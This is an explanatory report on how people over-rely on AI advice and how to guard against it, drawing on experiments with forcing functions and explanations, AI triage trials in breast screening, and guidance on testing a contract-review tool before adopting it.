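People who first commit to their own answer have something to compare with the tool's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", changes to a task that make people stop and think. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to press a button to see it. Others saw it immediately.

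When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with one of the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. On these same questions, people with a forcing design chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people with no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

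Overall accuracy was about the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people with the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. They also rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so staff may dislike the version that best protects them from the AI's mistakes.

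A later trial with physicians found no overall advantage in deciding first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who gave their own answer first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and the three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who followed the instructions, deciding first took about a minute and a half (15%) longer per case.

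The quality of the advice may explain why the two experiments differ. The AI in the medical trial scored at least as well as the physicians and its advice contained no planted errors, so there was less to gain from protecting a physician's own answer from the AI's influence. Physicians in that trial who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggest that these answers influenced an analysis that was meant to be independent. An office that wants a second opinion should therefore give the tool the case without the clerk's answer.

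With the contract tool, deciding first would usually save no time, because the clerk would still spend the full hour on every contract. The method suits work where a first judgement takes seconds or minutes, or where a person has to do the reading anyway.

Asking reviewers a short question about the tool's work can take less time. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants thought it more helpful. Asking both questions didn't help further and may have done harm. For contracts, the question could be whether the tool's answer assumes that no later amendment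 changes the payment terms.

Other additions have had mixed results even when people decide first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got hints that didn't state the answer. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice but generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the warning helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions. People given hints relied more successfully on their own judgement but took significantly longer. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

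### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can help people catch errors if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), using five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze.

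The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves, but in the largest mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour where it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

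Every wrong route in these experiments went through a wall, so the explanation always contained visible proof of the error. A language model can fluently explain a wrong answer without any such sign. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

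Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no practical way to check the answer. They asked high-school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, to judge AI answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

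| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| a summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| the AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| an argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Showing people arguments for and against the answer was the only approach that raised acceptance of right answers and noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong ones, from 53% to 47%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that drop could be chance. People who saw both sides still accepted almost half of the wrong answers, so two-sided arguments are at best a partial substitute for evidence that a person can check.

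The evidence an AI tool shows its users also has to be relevant. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped quiz teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But teams also trusted explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface, though these features weren't the best predictors of whether the AI was right.

The contract tool could show the page with the payment clause highlighted, after software has confirmed that the quoted words are there. If this cut the time for a check from 12 minutes to 4, it would save 8 minutes per contract, even if the clerk caught the same share of errors. It would also be worth checking any answer less than 96% likely to be right, rather than only those below 89%. The clerk would still need to search for amendments, because a highlighted clause can be genuine but out of date.

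### Training, practice and accountability

General training has not been enough to protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians still did worse with flawed suggestions after a 20-hour course. In the traffic-light trial, physicians needed at least 10 hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, according to the trial's registration, yet the display still improved their scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat.

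Practice with known failures can teach people about a particular tool, but it may also make them too suspicious of it. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, whether their own answer to each practice question was right, and how the AI had done overall. With the overconfident AI, 74% recognised the overconfidence, up from 26%, and people followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its right advice, and the final results didn't significantly improve. Correcting the displayed confidence is therefore likely to work better than warning people about it.

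Feedback seems to help most when people have some knowledge of their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) reports experiments on how often language models changed people's minds. In the final rounds without feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time when people had started with low confidence and 44% when they had started with high confidence. Reliance fell to about the level expected by chance (21%) only when people were very confident in their first answer and had also learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. A new clerk who knows little about contracts may keep following a bad tool even after seeing it fail.

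Experienced people can improve with practice. The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied reduced their share of wrong final answers from 28% to 18% over the tournament, although the question themes also changed. For contracts, the office could have clerks check 20 old answers, including typical failures, and tell them the correct result after each one. This would take each clerk about four hours. If it raised the catch rate on short contracts by 5 percentage points without causing more needless rejections, each clerk would recover that time after about 115 contracts.

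Giving people more to lose from errors can also lead them to check more carefully. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of an experiment and 50 cents in the other half. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the pay was higher. This supports the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, but the experiment didn't test whether having to justify a decision to a manager has the same effect as a bonus.

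Incentives can't replace a way to check. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, but people who saw only the answer still accepted 53% of the wrong ones. Holding a clerk responsible for errors they have no practical way to find would mostly assign blame. If the clerk can find them, the office should also allow time for corrections, so that reporting an error doesn't put the clerk behind on other work.

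### Choosing a measure

None of these experiments compared all the measures, so the table combines their results with the cost estimates for the contract tool. A signal is strong if it rarely assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

| Measure | Checking cost | Errors | Signal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show corrected reliability for each case | expensive, so effort must go to the doubtful cases | frequent or rare | strong | people relax on confident errors |
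| Decide before seeing the advice | cheap, if a first judgement is quick | frequent or very costly | weak or none | extra time, less goodwill and more rejected right answers |
| Ask about the tool's assumptions | cheap or expensive | frequent or very costly | weak or none | a few minutes per case, and more questions may not help |
| Show evidence that a person can verify | expensive, if the evidence makes it cheap | frequent or rare | weak or none | omissions stay hidden |
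| Give arguments for and against | expensive, with no direct way to check | frequent | weak or none | more reading for a small and uncertain benefit |
| Practise on known failures | cheap or expensive | frequent enough to learn from | strong, with a simple visible pattern | staff time and possible distrust of right answers |
| Reward accuracy | cheap | frequent or very costly | weak or none | the cost of the rewards, and little effect if people can't check |

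## Letting the tool decide only the cases it is sure of: breast screening

With the measures in the previous section, a person judges every answer. An office can instead let the tool decide the cases it is likely to get right and refer the rest to someone who doesn't see the tool's answer. Researchers have tested this approach on a large scale in breast screening, one of the two fields where Sánchez finds the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and about six in every 1,000 women turn out to have cancer.

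### Two thresholds instead of one

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated referral using 1.2 million past exams from eight German screening sites. Their AI gave each exam a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to show cancer. They developed the AI and set its thresholds using data from six sites, then tested it on 82,851 exams from the other two.

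The researchers first let the AI decide every exam alone, using a single threshold above which an exam counted as suspicious. It found a smaller share of the cancers than a radiologist did (lower sensitivity) and cleared a smaller share of the healthy women (lower specificity). They then used two thresholds. They set the lower one so that 97% of the cancers in their tuning data scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of the healthy exams scored below it. Exams below the lower threshold counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and exams above the upper one counted as suspicious. The radiologist decided the exams in between without seeing the AI's score.

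| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly set aside as normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI at both ends, radiologist in between | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |

The combination beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on sensitivity and, before rounding, 1.0 on specificity. Out of every 1,000 cancers, the radiologist alone finds 872 and the combination finds 898. If the lower threshold worked as well on the new sites as on the tuning data, the AI cleared about 30 of those 1,000 cancers without a radiologist reading them, though the radiologist would have missed some of them anyway. In that case, for the combination to find 26 more cancers overall, the upper threshold must have caught between 26 and 56 that the radiologist missed. The AI made most of its mistakes on exams with middling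 scores, which this arrangement leaves to the radiologist.

Leibig and colleagues tried 16 pairs of thresholds, and half of them improved both sensitivity and specificity. One pair set aside 73.8% of exams and raised specificity by 2.5 points, while keeping sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's. Another set aside only 44.5% and raised sensitivity by 6.1 points, but lowered specificity by 2.4. The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call back a healthy woman, just as the contract office's cut-offs depend on how serious a missed error is. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, therefore treats the workload saving as a setting the operator chooses and not as a property of the AI.

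### What the simulation assumed

Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident call by the AI, even the wrong ones. They also counted only cancers that screening had found, so their data leaves out any cancer that both radiologists missed and a doctor diagnosed a year later. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. At that rate, a radiologist who finds 87% of the cancers found by screening finds roughly 61% of all cancers.

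Any reader, human or AI, looks better when the count leaves out cancers diagnosed after the screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on 115,973 British exams. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, and 54.1% when they added those diagnosed over the next 39 months. With the later cancers included, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%.

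Vara, the Berlin company that sells the German software, paid for the simulation and helped collect and analyse the data and prepare the paper. The authors who didn't work for Vara controlled the data and made the final decision to publish. A simulation by the seller is enough reason to run a trial, but not to leave exams unread.

### The software in German clinics

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of Vara's product at 12 German sites that covered about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara staff again co-wrote the paper. The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and marked the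 suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept or reject the warning.

With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI. Some used Vara's viewer to read the exams the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for who read each exam and whether the AI had tagged it normal.

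Before the correction, the detection rates per 1,000 were 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The finding that recalls didn't rise therefore depends entirely on the correction. Other statistical methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, but none can rule out hidden differences between the groups as well as random assignment does.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, or 48%, whereas in the simulation they accepted every one. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. That could account for most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, although the other radiologist may have spotted some of these cancers too. The researchers couldn't yet tell how many of the rejected warnings were right, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up.

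Radiologists found few cancers by checking the exams that the AI was confident were normal, given the time they spent and the number of women they recalled. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal and recalled 1,905 women to do so. They recalled 95 women for each cancer found in these exams, compared with about 6 in the other exams. A reading took 39 seconds on average for an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds for any other. If both radiologists took that long, they spent about 170 hours per cancer found on exams tagged normal, and about two and a half hours per cancer on the rest. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15% lower.

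The tag may also have made radiologists less thorough. When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the AI had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. When at least one of them used it, the rate was 1.3 per 10,000. This is weak evidence, because there were few cancers and the groups were not randomized, but it fits the experiments in which radiologists missed cancers that an AI had failed to mark.

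### Leaving the low-risk exams unread

A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested what happens when nobody reads the exams that an AI rates as low risk. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the exams of the same 31,301 women in Córdoba, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In the ordinary strategy, two radiologists read every exam. In the other, a different product, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Because every exam went through both strategies, no woman depended on the AI alone.

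The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768, and raised the number of cancers found from 198 to 228, or from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%, which exceeded the 5% limit the researchers had set beforehand. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* mistakenly reports that the recall rate met this limit. However, the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. There were roughly 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers, and about 13% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies.

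Ordinary reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and 11 of these were in exams that the strategy left unread. Both strategies may have missed other cancers. Because every woman went through both strategies, the trial couldn't compare how many cancers appeared later after each strategy.

### A randomised trial with a later outcome

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. It used the same version of Transpara as the Spanish trial, but more cautiously. One radiologist read every exam, and exams that Transpara gave its top score of 10 got a second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported 44.2% fewer readings with the AI, and 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with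 double reading. The recall rate was 8% higher with the AI, which could be due to chance.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial shows that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that the AI reduces them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*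 presented the result as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

The AI group also had higher sensitivity, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. In this trial, sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which is 338/(338 + 82) with the AI and 262/(262 + 93) without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of those would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

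Other studies suggest that a programme shouldn't count on finding more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined studies published up to 2024. In those that used an AI to sort exams, the detection rate was 1.02 times that of double reading (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07). Reducing the number of readings without detecting fewer cancers would still be a good result where radiologists are scarce.

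### How many cancers are in the low-risk pile

The table compares the cancers radiologists found in exams the AI rated low risk. The MASAI row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. The Spanish rows are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Study | Low-risk exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 10,000 exams |
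|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI viewer used | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, AI viewer not used | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |
| MASAI | 30,464 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Spanish trial, ordinary mammograms | about 10,800 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Spanish trial, tomosynthesis | about 9,100 | 9 | 9.8 |

At 2 cancers per 10,000 exams, 99.98% of the low-risk exams are normal, but about 99.4% of a pile chosen at random would be normal too, because so few women have cancer. The share of all detected cancers that end up in the low-risk pile is more informative. In the MASAI analysis, that pile held 76% of the exams but only 6 of the 244 cancers, or 2.5%. An office whose tool rarely makes mistakes should likewise ask what share of all the errors are in the answers nobody checks.

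The last row concerns tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. The Spanish researchers used the same software and cut-off for tomosynthesis and ordinary mammograms, but the rate of cancers in the unread exams was about five times as high for tomosynthesis. Nine cancers are too few for a precise rate, and tomosynthesis may reveal cancers that nobody could have seen on an ordinary mammogram. Even so, a hospital that tested the cut-off only on ordinary mammograms and then used it for tomosynthesis would have underestimated how many visible cancers were in the exams it left unread.

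People may also have information about a case that the software lacks. Among the MASAI exams with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls (114 of 440) were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that leaves exams unread needs another way to act on symptoms that women report.

### When the threshold stops fitting

A threshold can be wrong even when the score still ranks exams well. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system in the background at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on data from 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its ranking was as good as before (AUROC 0.98). After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates over the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. They noticed the problem quickly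 because excess recalls are visible immediately. If the thresholds had been too high instead, the missed cancers might have taken years to appear.

Different equipment can have a similar effect. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss exams from three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, the AI flagged 23.5% of exams from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% from the Philips ones, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found. A separate threshold for each make reduced the misses on Philips machines to 8 and cut the share of all exams it flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. The AI still did poorly on the Philips images, perhaps because its developer had trained it mostly on images from other makers' machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop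 using an AI on some machines.

### What other uses of AI lack

Referral works in breast screening partly because developers have many cases with known outcomes. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and a clear exam two years later confirms most of the normal results. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 exams, with over 10,000 cancers marked, while the contract office has only 200 past cases. With that many exams, the developers can measure error rates at the ends of the scale, where mistakes are rare.

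Mammograms are also unusually uniform. A German screening exam consists of four standard views, and the women screened are of similar age and have no symptoms. Even so, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that British machines differed in their settings and that their software changed over time. Supplier contracts vary much more than mammograms do, and people can ask a chatbot about anything.

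The AI's score also ranks exams well. Leibig and colleagues' AI had an AUROC of 0.95 at the new sites, and 0.98 on the exams it decided itself. These AUROCs measure how well the score ranks cancers above healthy exams, while those for stated confidence measure how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. Letting the AI decide the exams at the two ends of the scale is justified because it was more accurate than the radiologist on them. The ranking is much weaker for cancers that people miss. In the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for cancers found at screening to 93.5%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed the same.

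Few other uses meet all these conditions. Programmers often have tests that show whether a repair worked, so they can build a large record, but their tasks vary widely and the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying good repairs. Stated confidence ranked answers better for web research in the tests by Li and colleagues, but a user asking a new question usually has no record of similar questions with known answers. When a chatbot helps a doctor with a written case, the inputs aren't uniform and the outcomes aren't quick and certain. The closest match is repetitive work on standard documents, such as invoices or contracts that use the same form, where someone regularly checks a sample of the results.

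An office without a signal that good can still copy PRAIM's warnings. Suppose a missed error wastes 2,000 minutes, so the office has a clerk do every contract by hand, and the clerk gets one in ten wrong. On short contracts with clean scans, the tool is right 90% of the time. If the office runs it after the clerk has finished, and the two make their mistakes independently, their answers differ on about 19% of these contracts. Running the tool and spending 12 minutes on each difference adds an average of 4.3 minutes per contract. The tool is right and the clerk wrong on 9% of contracts, so even if the clerk accepts only half of those corrections, as the radiologists did with the warnings, the office avoids wasting an average of 90 minutes per contract. The check stops saving time only if the clerk also switches to the tool's answer in nearly half of the cases where the clerk was right and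 the tool is wrong.

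## Testing the tool on your own work, before and after adopting it

The breast screening trials tested the software, the thresholds and the radiologists together. An office can do the same on a small scale by having its clerks handle some real contracts with the tool and others without it.

### Setting up the trial

The office should first write down which answers it will accept, what a missed error costs and what result would persuade it to adopt the tool, so that nobody can change these afterwards. It should then pick contracts at random from recent work, including poor scans and unusual cases, but leave out any it used to choose its cut-offs. If the office plans to use a signal to decide which answers to trust, someone should record that signal for each contract before seeing the tool's answer.

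A coin toss then decides whether a clerk handles each contract with or without the tool. The toss has to come after the contract is on the list, or clerks may steer the easy ones towards the tool. Clerks should work to their usual deadlines, because people who know they are being watched may check more carefully. The office can also run the tool on the contracts done by hand, at 2 minutes each, so that every contract adds to the estimate of the tool's reliability. About 30 contracts should go through the tool five times each, because it can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same contract.

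For each contract, the clerk records all the time spent, including writing requests, checking answers and redoing work. Two reviewers then judge the finished answers separately and settle their disagreements. The answers are in a common format that doesn't show which ones involved the tool. Wrong answers that clerks accepted count as missed errors.

### How many contracts are enough

Suppose the trial covers 200 contracts, half of them short. The table compares the tool's results with the break-even reliability of 48%. The 95% interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

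| Contracts | Right | 95% interval | What it says about using the tool on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | nothing definite |
| All 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% | probably not worthwhile |
| 100 short | 70 | 60% to 78% | worthwhile |
| 100 long | 10 | 6% to 17% | not worthwhile |

Testing four times as many contracts only halves the width of the interval. With 50 contracts, the office can't tell whether the tool saves time or wastes it.

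The break-even reliability is also uncertain, because it depends on the catch rate. If clerks use the tool on 100 of the contracts and it gets 60 wrong, they might catch 48 of the errors. That is a catch rate of 80%, with an interval from 68% to 88%, so the break-even reliability could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. The result for all 200 contracts therefore counts against the tool if the catch rate is 80% or lower, but is inconclusive if the rate is nearer 88%. The results for short and long contracts hold for any catch rate in that interval.

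Comparing the total time per contract takes even more contracts. The 100 contracts done with the tool would average 66.8 minutes, with an interval of about 55 to 79 minutes, so the average could still equal the 60 minutes a contract takes by hand. Most of this spread comes from the roughly 12 contracts with missed errors, each of which adds 200 minutes. The office would need about 310 contracts done with the tool to rule out an average of 60 minutes, even if every contract done by hand took exactly an hour.

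A run of perfect results can also mislead. A tool that is wrong on 1% of cases still has a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰), so an office that finds no errors in 300 accepted answers can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. In general, if a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the office finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

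The more time a missed error would waste, the more evidence the office needs before it stops checking a group of contracts. If a missed error would waste 200 minutes, the office can skip the check when fewer than 11% of the answers are wrong, and 28 right answers in a row would be enough to show that. At 2,000 minutes, the limit is 0.8%, and the office would need about 390 in a row. But a tool that is wrong on 5% of cases, well under the 11% limit, gets 28 in a row right only about a quarter of the time. A sample of 100 with no more than five errors gives the same assurance for the 11% limit, and the tool is more likely to pass that test.

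### Why impressions are not enough

Asking the clerks whether the tool saves time would be much easier than running a trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how well people can judge whether AI saves them time. They recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

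Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning. The programmers were free to ignore the AI on any task, so they must often have used it where it slowed them down.

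The slowdown applied to people who knew their projects very well and used the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools that August, which *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

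Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because programmers kept the work best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. A participant in the first trial describes similar reluctance in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so that trial may also have missed some of the benefit. Time was also harder to measure because some programmers did other work while an AI agent was running.

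METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much more. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported a median threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between AI's perceived and measured effects.

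Coding tools have improved a lot since early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to their effect. But experienced people misjudged the tools' effect on their own speed by about 39 percentage points, and an office has no reason to expect its clerks to judge this better. The office should run its comparison early, before the clerks become unwilling to work without the tool.

### Why suppliers' figures are not enough

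LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in its legal research tools, and Thomson Reuters said its products avoided hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions, fixed in advance, to three of the companies' tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly said that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. These results differ from the companies' claims partly because the companies and the researchers counted different things, since a citation can be real and still not support the sentence it follows.

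Later tests gave different results for different products and questions. LawNext (2025) reports a blind test by the company Vals AI, in which three specialist tools and ChatGPT each answered 79% to 81% of 210 legal research questions correctly, compared with 71% for lawyers without AI. But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, and a third large supplier, vLex, withdrew before publication, so the test was little help to a buyer considering their products.

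In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw AI was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the legal provisions that existed. Westlaw AI found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong.

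The way the researchers asked the question also mattered. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. An office should therefore test a tool the way its clerks will use it.

The same study shows why a trial needs more than one reviewer. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. STARA, a tool developed by a team that included some of the researchers, seemed to be right on 83% of the questions. But of the 181 provisions it reported that weren't in the survey, 135 were real ones the lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't make a full correction for the commercial tools, so the comparison somewhat favours their own.

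*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that independent tests of legal AI are rare and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks. A buyer will therefore seldom find a test that covers both the current version of a product and the kind of work the buyer does.

Hospitals had a similar experience with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version, made by the records company Epic. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, an independent test found an AUROC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), lower than the figures in earlier reports. The alarm caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were right.

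The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that is trained on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The second version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But results varied widely between institutions and false alarms were still common, so the researchers advise each hospital to run its own test.

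A tool's performance figure can be accurate without reflecting what staff experience. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers scored each hospital stay once. When they scored every prediction made during a stay, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-prediction figures are closer to what staff experience, because staff have to deal with alerts one at a time.

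### Counting finished work

A trial can also measure the wrong result, such as how much code people write instead of how much software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps did not.

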